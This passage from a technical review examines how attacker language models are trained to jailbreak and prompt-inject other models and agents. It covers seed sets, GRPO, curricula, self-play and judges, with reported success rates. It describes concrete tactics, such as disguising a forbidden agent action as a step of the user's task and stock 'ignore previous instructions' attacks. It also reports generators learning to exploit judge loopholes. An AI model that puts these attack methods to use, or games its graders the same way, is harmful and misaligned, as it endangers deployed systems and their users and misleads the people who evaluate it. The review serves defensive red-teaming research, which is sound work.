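The equation separates the lessons, but training mixes them because the same network weights store them all. From a hundred role-play seeds, a generator learns both a willingness to write attacks and a habit of using role-play. A developer who wants only the willingness has to choose seeds with varied tactics or stop training early.

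It is uncertain how much a generator needs to be taught to be willing to play an attacker. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, trained a small model to play a malicious user over several turns. They fine-tuned it on simulated dialogues first, reasoning that safety-trained models "might resist" the role by breaking character or refusing the harmful goal, but they did not measure how often this happened. They then froze the simulated user and used RL to train a different model, a monitor that watches the conversation and steers the target away from harm. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how the fine-tuning would have affected RL on the attacker itself.

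Their benchmark gives some reason to doubt that the problem is severe. In their evaluations, an off-the-shelf model, Qwen3-14B, played the malicious user by following a written plan. Against Llama-3.1-8B, these conversations produced a harm score of 86%, compared with 10% when the whole request arrived in one message. A detailed plan apparently got Qwen3-14B to play the role without fine-tuning. Another way to reduce the problem is to start from a model without safety training. Kwon and colleagues trained a base model as the generator and used its instruction-tuned version as the target.

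Whether SFT determines the topics of the attacks depends on the instructions the generator receives. Kwon and colleagues gave theirs the same general instruction every time, so any preference among topics had to come from the model and its training. Other generators receive a specific goal for each attack, so the list of goals used in RL largely determines the topics. A developer can cover a missing topic by adding goals to that list, without collecting new attacks.

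Tactics are harder to add, and the reference model can keep the generator close to the ones it has. Kwon and colleagues' method found 20 distinct kinds of successful attack when they multiplied the reward by the probability that the reference model gave to the attack, and 108 when they used the reference model only to reject gibberish. They attribute the difference to the generator being confined to the reference model's distribution. Any reference model confines the generator to some extent, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the seeds from that of the underlying model.

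### MTSA: a hundred dialogues from hand-written examples

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to attack over several turns of conversation. They sorted known multi-turn attacks into four tactics: asking for the opposite of what the attacker wants, splitting a request into milder questions, playing a role, and mixing these approaches. They wrote a few examples of each by hand and prompted a model to produce full dialogues. They call the result a "think-before-attack" dataset because, before each question, the model writes down its assessment of the target's last reply and what to try next.

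The team produced 400 dialogues and tried seed sets of 50, 100, 200 and 400, choosing the dialogues least similar to each other for the smaller sets. They ran SFT and one round of further training on each set, and the 100-dialogue set gave the best combination of harmful replies and diversity. Three passes through that set in batches of eight take only about 38 weight updates. This fits the argument that the generator needs few examples to learn format and willingness, but the smaller sets were also more varied by design, so the effect of size alone is unclear.

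The further training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler relative of RL. From several attempts at the same point in a conversation, the team takes the one with the highest reward, w, and the one with the lowest, l. The generator then minimises

L = −log σ(β · log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β · log[π(l)/π_ref(l)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start π equals π_ref, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the value used here, doubling the probability of w and halving that of l lowers the loss to 0.63. DPO approximately optimises the same penalised objective as the RL in the previous sections.

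The team ran three rounds of this, with 600 attack goals in each, and trained the target to resist at the same time. The reward combined the harmfulness of the target's replies with a bonus for diversity. After each round, the updated generator became the next reference model. This loosens the tie to the SFT model, but less than one might expect. If every round reached its ideal solution, the final distribution would be

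π₃(x) ∝ π_SFT(x) · exp([r₁(x) + r₂(x) + r₃(x)]/β)

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the average rewards in the three rounds. Two attacks with equal total rewards still keep the odds they had after SFT, which gives the diversity bonus an important job.

On 200 AdvBench requests, the average success rate across six targets was 58.1% after the first round and 63.9% after the third. Guo and colleagues report no success rate for the SFT model alone, and none of their ablations (repeats of an experiment with one component taken out) removes SFT. The closest one keeps the supervised stage but removes the written thoughts from the dialogues, and replies to the resulting generator were much less harmful.

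Two other results suggest that the seeds shaped the tactics. When the team replaced the underlying model, Zephyr-7B, with Qwen2.5-7B, the attacks became more varied but the replies were about equally harmful, with harm scores peaking at 3.22 for Zephyr and 3.20 for Qwen on a scale from 1 to 5. In longer conversations, the score was highest at the third turn, at 3.49, and fell to 2.15 by the eighth. The team attributes this to their attack strategy, which requires the generator to succeed within the first few turns. Training conversations also stopped at five turns, so the seeds may not be the only cause.

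Guo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that dialogues built from manual templates cannot exceed the coverage and quality of the initial dataset. They did not test this, but choosing the least similar dialogues can't supply a tactic that none of the 400 contains.

### Investigator agents: seeds that are mostly not attacks

Seeds do not have to be failures. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, took ordinary prompts, recorded the target's reply to each, and trained a generator to predict the prompt from the reply. The loss is the usual SFT loss, with π(x | y), the probability of prompt x given reply y, in place of π(x).

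After training, the generator can take a reply that the target model should never produce and write a prompt that might lead to it. For jailbreaks, the generator trained for one pass on pairs of prompts and replies from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT.

This teaches the format of a prompt and how to match its topic to a reply. It doesn't ask the generator to play an attacker. The next stage is DPO, in which the preferred prompt is the one that makes the desired reply more probable. The third stage, which the team bases on an optimisation method called Frank–Wolfe, looks for prompts unlike those already found. Success rates after each stage show where the seeds were enough:

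| What the target should produce | SFT (%) | SFT and DPO (%) | All three stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful sentence, word for word | 2.6 | 98.8 | 97.7 |
| Help with a harmful request | 42 | 98 | 98 |
| A common misconception, stated as fact | 81.7 | 83.7 | 85.2 |
| Behaviour that fits a psychiatric description | 75.5 | 80.6 | 80.7 |

The generator had 25 attempts in each case. SFT on ordinary conversations was nearly enough to elicit misconceptions and odd behaviour, which safety training presumably does less to prevent, but it was far from enough to elicit harmful sentences. Matching the topic doesn't help much when the target is trained to refuse it, and the generator had to learn the tactic through DPO.

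The tactic it supplied was often repetition, in which the prompt orders the target to say the sentence back. To find alternatives, the third stage lowers the reward for prompts that earlier versions of the generator would have written:

reward = log p(y | x) − λ · log π_earlier(x | y)

Here p is the target's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, and π_earlier is the average of the generators from previous rounds. For harmful sentences, λ was 0.5, so if the earlier generators were 1,000 times as likely to write one prompt as another, the more likely prompt loses about 3.5 points relative to the other. Each round starts again from the SFT model, and the final generator is a mixture of the generators from all the rounds.

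For harmful sentences, this raised the entropy of the prompts from 0.107 after DPO to 3.416 for the mixture. The entropy overstates how much changed, because the sample prompts from later rounds still order the target to repeat the sentence, only in stranger wording. The method did better on ordinary web text, which gives the target nothing to refuse. In later rounds, those prompts moved from repetition to openings that listed facts or led naturally into the desired text.

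Li and colleagues didn't test their recipe without SFT, but they did change the seeds. WildChat contains real users' prompts, and some of those may be jailbreaks. The team therefore repeated the experiment with UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations. They trained both generators against Llama-3.1 8B and tested the attacks on other models, using 50 harmful requests:

| Target | Success with WildChat seeds (%) | Success with UltraChat seeds (%) |
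|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B (used in training) | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 98 | 88 |
| GPT-4o (system message) | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-4o (user message) | 16 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 0 |

Seeding the generator with WildChat rather than UltraChat prompts made no difference to its success on the training target, Llama. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the generator succeeded on 13 of 50 requests with WildChat seeds and on none with UltraChat seeds, an effect that a developer who tested only on the training target would have missed. A plausible explanation is that the human jailbreaks in WildChat taught tactics that work on many models, whereas the generator trained without them found weaknesses particular to Llama. But WildChat's prompts also differ from UltraChat's in other ways, such as how natural they sound, and the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible.

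### Jailbreak-R1, with and without the supervised stage

Of these three recipes, only Jailbreak-R1 comes with a version that skips SFT. Guo and colleagues took their seeds from WildTeaming, a project based on jailbreaks that real users had tried. They applied three filters:

- They removed jailbreaks longer than 1,024 tokens, which also excludes any tactic that depends on great length.
- A small classifier, trained on 7,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled, removed those that no longer asked for the original harmful goal.
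- A clustering algorithm helped them pick the 2,000 most diverse of the rest.

None of these filters checks whether a jailbreak works.

The team showed each human-written jailbreak to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model they were about to train, and had it write out its reasoning and then its own attack in that style on a randomly chosen goal. They used these outputs as seeds instead of the human text so that the seeds would be closer to what the model would naturally write and SFT would have less to change. However, the seeds lose any part of a human tactic that Qwen cannot or will not imitate.

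SFT made two passes through the 2,000 attacks, or about 500 updates. Telling the model to think before attacking did not improve its success rate before SFT, but fine-tuning it on examples that included reasoning did. The reasoning format alone was evidently not enough, and the generator also had to learn what to write in it.

The two RL stages that follow both use groups of six attacks on the same goal:

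- In the exploration stage, with 1,000 goals, there is no target. An attack earns 1 point if it still asks for the goal, plus up to 1 point according to how different it is from the others in its group.
- In the jailbreak stage, with 5,000 goals, an attack earns 1 point plus the diversity bonus if the target fails, and nothing otherwise. The team first weakened the target by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful answers. They made three versions, and the generator trained against the weakest first and the strongest last.

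The weakened targets address the cold-start problem by making successes easier to find, rather than by improving the generator as SFT does. SFT had not solved the problem here. After SFT and exploration, the team trained the generator against the original target, but successes were too rare for the reward to rise steadily.

The version without SFT, Jailbreak-R1-Zero, goes through the same two RL stages as the full recipe. Averaged over eight targets, it succeeded on 56% of the test goals, compared with 65% for the full recipe, and its diversity score was 0.86, compared with 0.98. The full recipe's lead in success rate was largest on Gemini 2.0 and Llama-3 8B, at 16.5 points each. On Vicuna-7B, the easiest target, Jailbreak-R1-Zero scored 2 points higher. The rates are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 goals per target. With that many goals, the gap on Vicuna could easily be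 chance, but those on Gemini and Llama-3 probably are not.

Zero needed fewer attempts per success, averaging 1.72 against 2.05. If this average excludes goals for which all five attempts failed, part of Zero's advantage may come from succeeding mainly on easier goals.

The fall in diversity without SFT is the more surprising result, because SFT made the questions less varied in the 2022 experiment. Guo and colleagues found that SFT substantially increased both diversity and success, and that later training raised success further but lost some of the diversity. According to them, RL without prior knowledge of jailbreaks settles on whatever works first. The source of the seeds probably matters too. The 2022 seeds came from the generator's own output, while Guo and colleagues' seeds began as jailbreaks from many people and were filtered for diversity. However, the diversity score does not measure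 coverage.

The results also call for caution because they give no spread across repeated training runs, and because the training goals included 397 requests from HarmBench, the benchmark used for testing. This overlap probably raises both versions' scores, so it affects the comparison between them less than the scores themselves. Because Zero also trained against weakened targets, the experiment doesn't show how it would have done against a target that almost never failed. Skipping SFT removed the examples of format, reasoning and tactics all at once, so the experiment also doesn't show which of these Zero lacked most. A third version, fine-tuned on correctly formatted but unremarkable attacks, would have helped to separate their effects.

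Kwon and colleagues later tested the released Jailbreak-R1 generator on a target it had not trained against, with a different judge. It succeeded in 7.4% of 1,024 attempts. When they grouped similar attacks, these roughly 75 successes formed about 75 clusters, so hardly any two were alike. A generator they had fine-tuned on the two public lists and then trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, succeeded in 91.7% of attempts, and its roughly 940 successes formed three clusters.

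## Whether reinforcement learning needs a supervised start

Jailbreak-R1-Zero, the version of Jailbreak-R1 that skipped SFT, still succeeded on 56% of its test goals. It had the help of weakened targets, but the result is awkward for the usual case for a warm start, which is that RL can't get going without one. That case has three premises:

- RL learns only from differences in reward among the inputs the generator tries.
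- A robust target defeats nearly all of an untrained generator's attempts, so the rewards hardly differ.
- SFT on known failures raises the success rate of those early attempts.

All three are broadly true, but they don't make SFT necessary. A developer can also create differences in reward, as several teams have, by choosing easier targets or tasks, scoring attempts in more detail, or starting from a stronger model.

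### How GRPO learns from a group

Most of these teams used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or something close to it. For each task the generator writes a group of K inputs, which earn rewards r₁ to r_K. Each input then gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − m) / (σ + ε)

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes inputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits the incentive to move any probability far in one update.

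In a group of eight inputs, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a lone success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four inputs succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1, so a success carries more weight when it is the only one. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero.

When one attempt in a thousand succeeds, only 0.8% of groups of eight are useful, so the developer needs roughly 1,000 attempts to get one useful group. At a success rate of 5%, about 34% of groups contain a success, and the number of attempts per useful group falls to 24. Larger groups don't help much. With 64 inputs per group and a 0.1% success rate, 6% of groups contain a success, but each group takes eight times as many attempts.

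An average success rate can also be misleading. If the 5% comes from a generator that always succeeds on one task in twenty and always fails on the rest, every group contains only successes or only failures, and GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. SFT that perfects the generator on a few easy tasks would raise the average without reducing the cold-start problem.

### Training against easier targets first

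Yin and colleagues trained a generator to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra, and tested it on AgentDyn, whose 560 cases cover shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. Training directly against either model produced no successful injections, even with ten attempts per case.

PISmith is an RL algorithm designed for scarce rewards. It gives extra weight to rare successes and encourages more varied outputs when rewards are low. But the weighting has no effect if no attempt succeeds, and more varied outputs help only if one of them works.

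The team then trained the same generator against a sequence of increasingly robust targets, known as a curriculum, and kept the tasks and the algorithm the same throughout:

| Training targets, in order | Tested on | ASR@1 (%) | ASR@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6 | 93.8 |
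| Terra | Terra | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3 | 45.0 |

The generator began as Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an ordinary chat model with 4 billion parameters, and the team describes no SFT on attacks. Its instructions stated the goal and asked for an authoritative, urgent tone, and it learned the rest from reward. The experiment therefore supports the premise that a robust target can leave RL with too little reward to learn from, but it also shows that this problem can be avoided without a seed set.

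RL against Terra worked even though the generator had rarely succeeded beforehand. Before the Terra stage, the team froze each generator and made ten attempts at each of the 180 GitHub cases used for training. The generator that had trained only on GPT-5-nano failed all 1,800 times. The one that had also trained on Luna succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, or about 34 times, spread over 11 of the 180 cases. After RL against Terra, it could solve about 105 of the 180 within ten attempts. It also succeeded on 45% of the daily-life cases and 32% of the shopping cases, neither of which it had trained on.

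Failure on all 1,800 attempts is statistically compatible with a true average success rate of up to about 0.17%, so it doesn't prove that success was impossible. Yin and colleagues make the same point, and claim only that the rate was too low to learn from within their budget.

The curriculum failed when GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-5-nano as the intermediate target. ASR@10 on Luna fell from 87.5% to 1.4%, although the generator had learned to beat GPT-4o-mini. The team's comparison of the attacks on a single case suggests why. Against GPT-4o-mini, the generator learned to cancel the user's request and demand a different action, an open conflict that robust models are trained to reject. Against GPT-5-nano, it learned to present the unwanted action as a step in carrying out the user's request. In later stages, the generator kept this approach but dropped most of the pressure and threats around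 it.

One case is weak evidence about style, but the success rates are clear enough, and they are relevant to SFT too. A seed set collected from weak targets, as much of Anthropic's archive was, could teach the generator the same unproductive habits as training against a weak target. A seed's past success on some system matters less than whether it helps the generator succeed occasionally against the next target.

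Yin and colleagues turn this into a rule for building the curriculum. After each stage, the developer tests the frozen generator on the available targets and next trains it against the most robust one it can attack successfully at least occasionally. The test takes far less compute than a full training run and would work equally well after SFT.

A trained generator can also serve as the starting point for other targets. The generator whose training ended on Terra reached an ASR@10 of 21.8% to 95.4% on six models it had never trained against. The untrained Qwen model scored zero on five of them and 0.2% on the sixth, Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2. Continued RL against Muse-Spark-1.2 raised the trained generator's ASR@10 on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. The improvement carried over to the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, where the generator scored 73.9% after the additional training and 22.0% before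 it.

This is effectively a warm start, with an old generator in place of a seed set. It presumably also passes on the old generator's tendencies, but Yin and colleagues didn't measure diversity. They also didn't compare the curriculum with SFT on known injections, so a few hundred good seeds might have provided the same starting point for less money. Cost matters here because the team couldn't afford an RL stage against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the family, even though the generator already had an ASR@10 of 7.3% on it.

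### Choosing tasks and rewards that give an early signal

Making the tasks easier works as well as making the target easier. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a generator called Slingshot to manipulate an AI agent through conversation. Only the agent could use tools, such as e-mail and banking. Slingshot had to get the agent to take an action that the agent would normally refuse, such as sending out a user's passport number. A program checked whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call.

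Slingshot started reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without supervised fine-tuning, because there was no dataset of the kind of attack it was learning to generate. On 41 difficult test tasks, its success rate against a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 1.7% to 67.0%, and its ASR@10 rose from 15.0% to 80.4%. Training took about 156 GPU-hours, which is low for this kind of work.

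However, the starting model already succeeded occasionally on every task used for training, so this was not really a cold start. Nellessen and Kachman first had the untrained model make 100 attempts at each candidate task, and trained only on the 70 tasks where it succeeded between 6% and 20% of the time and most failures were refusals. They trained with groups of 16 attempts, and about 63% of groups that size contain both a success and a failure at a 6% success rate, rising to about 97% at 20%. In half of the training attempts, the agent also had no warning to be vigilant about security.

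The test tasks, too, were ones on which the untrained model had succeeded at least once in the initial 100 attempts. Slingshot therefore shows that RL can turn rare successes into reliable ones without a supervised start. It does not show whether RL alone works on tasks where the starting model never succeeds.

Its reward also told failures apart:

reward = (success + coherence) × penalties

Success is 0 or 1, and coherence is a judge's score from 0 to 1 for the attack's strategy, whatever the outcome. The penalties halve the reward if the agent refuses and multiply it by 0.4 if the agent ends the conversation. If two failed attacks each had a coherence score of 0.6, the one the agent refused would earn 0.3, and the one it simply didn't comply with would earn 0.6. RL can use that difference to train the attacker before any attack has succeeded.

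Removing the coherence score lowered the final success rate from 67.0% to 58.5%. The run without it also used single messages instead of conversations, but that change made little difference in a separate comparison. With well-chosen tasks, then, the detailed reward helped but was not essential.

Slingshot used RL without any seeds to imitate, but its attacks still converged on a narrow style of short, command-like instructions. These worked 56.0% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 28.3% for the untrained model given the same adversarial instructions. On GPT-5 Nano, though, training lowered the generator's success rate from 2.6% to 0.3% and its ASR@10 from 15.4% to 3.1%.

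*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGRPO, a method developed at Microsoft that starts from off-the-shelf Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its reward is even more detailed. One score measures how harmful and detailed the target's reply is, and another rates the generator's message for coherence, faithfulness to the goal and use of the assigned strategy. Generators that reason before answering get a third score for their reasoning, which is zero if they refuse to carry out the attack.

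The team standardises each score within its group before adding the scores together. If the target refuses all eight attempts, the score for harmful replies contributes nothing, but the ratings of the messages still differ, so training can continue.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which removes their scale, so even a tiny difference in score can produce a large advantage. If seven attempts score 0 and the eighth scores 0.01, the advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, the same as if the eighth had fully succeeded, apart from the effect of ε. This helps a lot when a small score reflects real progress. When it reflects only the judge's preferences or random noise, the generator is trained just as strongly in a meaningless direction. A detailed reward therefore replaces the cold-start problem with a heavier reliance on the judge.

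AdvGRPO also gives evidence on refusal, one of the obstacles SFT is supposed to remove. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, their starting models lost their trained tendency to refuse during the first RL stage, in which they wrote single-message attacks. The reasoning models often recognised the task as adversarial and censored themselves, which is the reason for the third score. The generator also commonly answered the harmful request itself instead of attacking the target, so the team set the reward to zero whenever the formatting showed this.

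Generators that no longer refused, including a version of GPT-4o whose refusals had been removed by SFT, were not automatically good attackers. If a supervised stage teaches a model only to be willing to attack, the model still has to learn most of the skill through RL.

### Self-play

In self-play, the generator and the target train against each other. The generator earns reward when an attack works, and the target when it resists. The target starts relatively weak and becomes more robust as the generator improves, so self-play can act as a curriculum that nobody has to design.

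The largest example is OpenAI's GPT-Red. In each round, the training program picks a task, a target model and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a web page or an e-mail. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as extracting private data, and writes an attack. It can test drafts on the target and revise them before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. The target then resumes its task with the attack in place, and RL updates both models.

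The drafts may help with the cold-start problem. With ordinary GRPO, eight failed attempts provide no training signal. A generator that can read the target's replies may learn enough from seven failures to succeed on the eighth attempt. Wallace and colleagues tested an untrained generator and found that it succeeded more often when it revised one attack over several queries than when it used the same number of queries for independent attempts.

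GPT-Red began with the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. The paper describes no supervised stage on known attacks, and its appendices contain only sample attacks and details of the evaluations. There may still have been such a stage, since OpenAI hasn't released the full training recipe. OpenAI had also been training its production models to resist GPT-Red's precursors for several versions, so GPT-5.5 had presumably been exposed to many known attacks as a target, though it had not been trained to write them.

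GPT-5.5 was already a capable attacker before this training. On scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, it did about as well as the human red-teamers when it had to submit a single attack without testing it first, and considerably better when it could query the target. A generator this capable has little need for SFT to find its first successful attacks.

OpenAI (2026) reported in *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* that, after self-play, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of these scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. Both figures come from OpenAI's internal replica of the contest. Some of GPT-Red's lead comes from access to the target, since GPT-5.5 improved considerably from that alone. Another test provides stronger evidence that training itself helped, because both models could query the target. On ten data-theft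 scenarios, with three runs each, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones and then stalled, while GPT-Red solved harder ones.

In OpenAI's preliminary self-play experiments with a single target, the generator often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. The team addressed this by training it against many targets, especially ones that are robust in different ways, so that no single attack works on all of them. In one demonstration, they trained a generator against nine fixed models and tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight, and many did not transfer.

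This shows that the generator adapted its attacks to the target. It is weaker evidence that the attacks on any one target varied, because a generator with only one kind of attack for each of nine models would produce a similar result. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red's attacks vary a lot within the same scenario, but they base this on reading the attacks and give no measurement. They also say, without showing the results, that training only the generator while holding the target fixed made collapse more likely and produced attackers that did worse on unfamiliar targets.

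Independent researchers made the same comparison on smaller models in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). They used five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles. The generator receives a plain request and must rewrite it, either disguising a harmful request or making a harmless one look suspicious enough to provoke a needless refusal. The original requests set the topic, but they are not prompts already known to cause failures.

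In some runs, Liu and colleagues use an SFT loss on ordinary conversations to keep the model pleasant to talk to, but this loss doesn't teach attacks. The generator learns the required layout, private reasoning followed by a public message, from a small reward for getting it right. So format is another skill the generator can learn without SFT, although SFT is a convenient way to teach it.

Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse than those from a generator trained against a fixed target, by a measure based on sentence embeddings. The fixed-target generator drifted towards a few patterns, such as requests to plan a disinformation campaign, even when the original requests were about other things.

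Liu and colleagues also analyse self-play as a game in which a judge scores each reply between −1 and 1, with harmful replies below 0. The generator tries to lower the score and the target tries to raise it. The paper proves that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, no input can draw a reply that scores below 0. If one did, the generator would switch to it, and the target could then do better by refusing, since a plain refusal scores 0.

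The theorem's result is good for the target, but it means that a generator at equilibrium has no successes left to learn from. Self-play can therefore end in the same lack of successes that a warm start is meant to fix. This can happen too early if the target improves faster than the generator. Bullwinkel and colleagues guard against this by training the generator alone, first on single messages and then on conversations, before training the target.

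They nevertheless found that GRPO tended to collapse the variety of attacks during joint training, and two recent techniques for preventing this did not fix it. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the loss of variety in three runs. These findings are compatible with Liu and colleagues' result. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training against a fixed target, whereas the other two studies compared a generator with earlier versions of itself, so self-play may slow the loss of variety without stopping it. The studies also used different algorithms, and Liu and colleagues' generator shares its weights with the target. None of these generators was first trained to imitate a seed set of attacks, so leaving out SFT does not prevent mode collapse.

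### When SFT is worth including

None of these experiments compares the same generator with and without SFT against a target it can't beat at first. Jailbreak-R1 comes closest, but both of its versions trained against weakened targets. The claim that SFT is sometimes necessary therefore rests on a mathematical argument about rewards, and it applies in fairly narrow circumstances.

Reinforcement learning would need a supervised start only if the generator failed on practically every task, the reward recorded only success or failure, and there were no suitable easier target to train on first. A developer testing a product with an unusual input format and no weaker related systems might be in this position. Even then, SFT helps only if the seeds lead to inputs that work on the actual target. For Jailbreak-R1's generator, SFT alone did not produce enough successes against the original target.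 If no known attack works on the target, the seeds must come from attacks on other systems, which can transfer very poorly, as happened with GPT-4o-mini.

SFT is more often useful than necessary. A small generator that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can learn without it, but the developer will pay for many failed attempts, which adds up when the target is expensive to run or each attempt is a long agent task. Seeds may also contain tactics that the generator would take very long to find by chance, so SFT can help even when RL has plenty of reward to learn from.

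The Terra result suggests that a little supervised training can be enough. If RL can start from a success rate of 1.9%, there is no reason to train the generator until it writes little besides imitations of the seeds. In the earlier example with families A, B and C, shifting the base model 5% of the way towards the seeds raises its success rate from 4% to 8.8%, and the share of groups of eight with both successes and failures from 28% to 52%. After RL, the undiscovered family C is also about ten times as common as it is with the half-and-half mixture.

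SFT on attacks seems unnecessary when the generator is already strong. GPT-5.5 could already match human red-teamers on one set of scenarios, and training it to imitate old attacks might have made its own attacks weaker. SFT also seems unnecessary for a smaller model if the developer can select tasks that the model sometimes solves, as with Slingshot, or find a sequence of progressively harder targets that it can learn to beat.

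It is less clear whether a generator that usually refuses needs a supervised start. If it declines to write an attack 99% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain only refusals, and a reward based only on the target's reply gives every attempt in those groups the same score. A handful of varied demonstrations would fix this with little effort, as would starting from a model without safety training. AdvGRPO worked without either, but it had a judge that scored the generator's own messages and reasoning. A developer who has only a pass-or-fail check on the target would have more reason to run a few supervised updates to get the generator to write attacks.

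## Overfitting to failures already found

Supervised fine-tuning fits the generator to a particular collection of past failures, and RL then fits it to a particular target and judge. The generator has overfitted if it does well with these and much worse with others. Success rates measured during training won't reveal this, because a generator can score very highly by repeatedly finding well-known failures.

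### Four kinds of overfitting

The most obvious kind is copying the wording of the seeds. To test for it, a developer converts the seeds and the generated inputs into embeddings and measures how close each generated input x is to its nearest seed:

s(x) = max over i of cos(e(x), e(xᵢ))

Here e(x) is the embedding of x, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Any two attacks on the same topic will be somewhat alike, so the developer can use the scores of known failures kept out of SFT as a baseline. If these average 0.6 and the generated inputs average 0.9, the generator is probably copying. RL can also lead to copying. In early experiments for *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, some instructions to the generator included an example attack, and the generator could learn to repeat it unless the reward penalised this.

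A generator can also write new sentences that use the same tactics and topics as the seeds. To test for this, the developer chooses a tactic that works on the target, such as role-play, and removes every example of it from the seeds. Removing seeds at random doesn't work, because the remaining seeds still use the same tactics. After training, the developer compares how often the generator succeeds with role-play to how often a generator that skipped SFT does. The test needs many attempts, because even a generator with no role-play successes in 1,000 attempts could have a true success rate of up to about 0.3%.

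A stricter test is to train a copy of the target to resist the attacks already found, then check which attacks still work. Kwon and colleagues found that attacks from Rainbow Teaming, which fills in a fixed grid of topics and styles, did poorly against models trained to resist similar topics or styles.

Overfitting to one target is easier to detect, because the developer can try the attacks on a model not used in training. In an extreme case covered in a later section, a generator succeeded 98% of the time against its own target and never against nine of ten others. Testing on one held-out model may not be enough, because in the general-purpose work, attacks learned against other models transferred better to Qwen3-8B than to Gemma-3-12B. Poor transfer isn't always a fault, since a company testing a single product wants to find that product's particular weaknesses. But the company may need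 a different generator for the next version.

The fourth kind is fitting the judge's errors. A developer can check for this by having people, or a different type of judge, re-score a sample of results from the start and end of RL. If people confirm 90% of the recorded successes at the start and 50% at the end, the generator has probably learned to exploit the judge. A constant error rate also makes the reported success rate wrong, but it isn't a sign of overfitting.

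In the early general-purpose experiments, for example, the judge for malware was a program that only checked whether the target's reply contained code. The generator learned to write vague requests for a script for security purposes, and the target often replied with some code, which counted as a success. In later experiments with the same detector, the team found that it also recorded some successes as failures, because it didn't recognise code in some languages. The sample for review should therefore include recorded failures.

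Seeds can make this problem worse. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates before RL how often a loophole in a judge will earn reward, based on how often the model already writes outputs that use it and how often the judge wrongly accepts them. Suppose a generator makes 500 attempts per update, 0.1% of them use a loophole, and the judge accepts half of those. The generator then gets one false success every four updates on average. If the seed set contains inputs that fooled the judge, and SFT raises the share of attempts using the loophole to 2%, the average becomes five false successes per update, and RL will quickly reinforce them.

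The second judge also needs checking. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned to agree with human labels matched them 80% of the time on the small set used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set. An automatic prompt optimiser also raised the pass rate on another judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by wrapping each answer in stock phrases that made the judge more likely to pass it.

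A generator can exploit the reward even when the judge makes no mistakes. Liu and colleagues gave their generator equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and instructed it to preserve the intent of each one when rewriting it. The version trained against a fixed target preserved intent only about half the time, the same rate it would achieve by ignoring whether the original request was harmful.

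### Whether a warm start biases discovery

The argument against a warm start rests on three disputable claims: known failures are a skewed sample of all failures, SFT reproduces the skew, and the KL penalty then preserves it.

Known failures are skewed, as Anthropic's archive showed, but so is the output of a generator that skips SFT. In Jailbreak-R1, SFT on a varied set of attacks derived from human jailbreaks made the generator's output more diverse. A skewed seed set does harm when it is less varied than what the generator would have written without it.

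SFT reproduces the proportions of each kind of attack in the seeds exactly only if it reaches the minimum of its loss, and developers usually stop well before that. Training on some kinds of attack may also make other kinds more likely, for instance if the generator learns the broader idea of disguising a request. The separate debate over how much models generalise from SFT is covered below.

The objection to the last step is that a long RL run with a weak penalty gives the generator room to move away from the seeds. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks changed considerably over long training. Early ones simply told the target to ignore previous instructions, while later ones included text that resembled the target's own reasoning. But GPT-Red isn't known to have started from a seed set, so its progress doesn't show that long RL can undo the effect of one.

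By the reweighting formula, a weaker penalty hardly helps an undiscovered failure while the known ones work equally well. But suppose that the target's developer has completely fixed the known families A and B from the earlier example, so that only the undiscovered family C still works. The formula then gives these shares for C:

| Penalty weight β | C's share, SFT model as reference (%) | C's share, base model as reference (%) |
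|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.9 | 12.9 |
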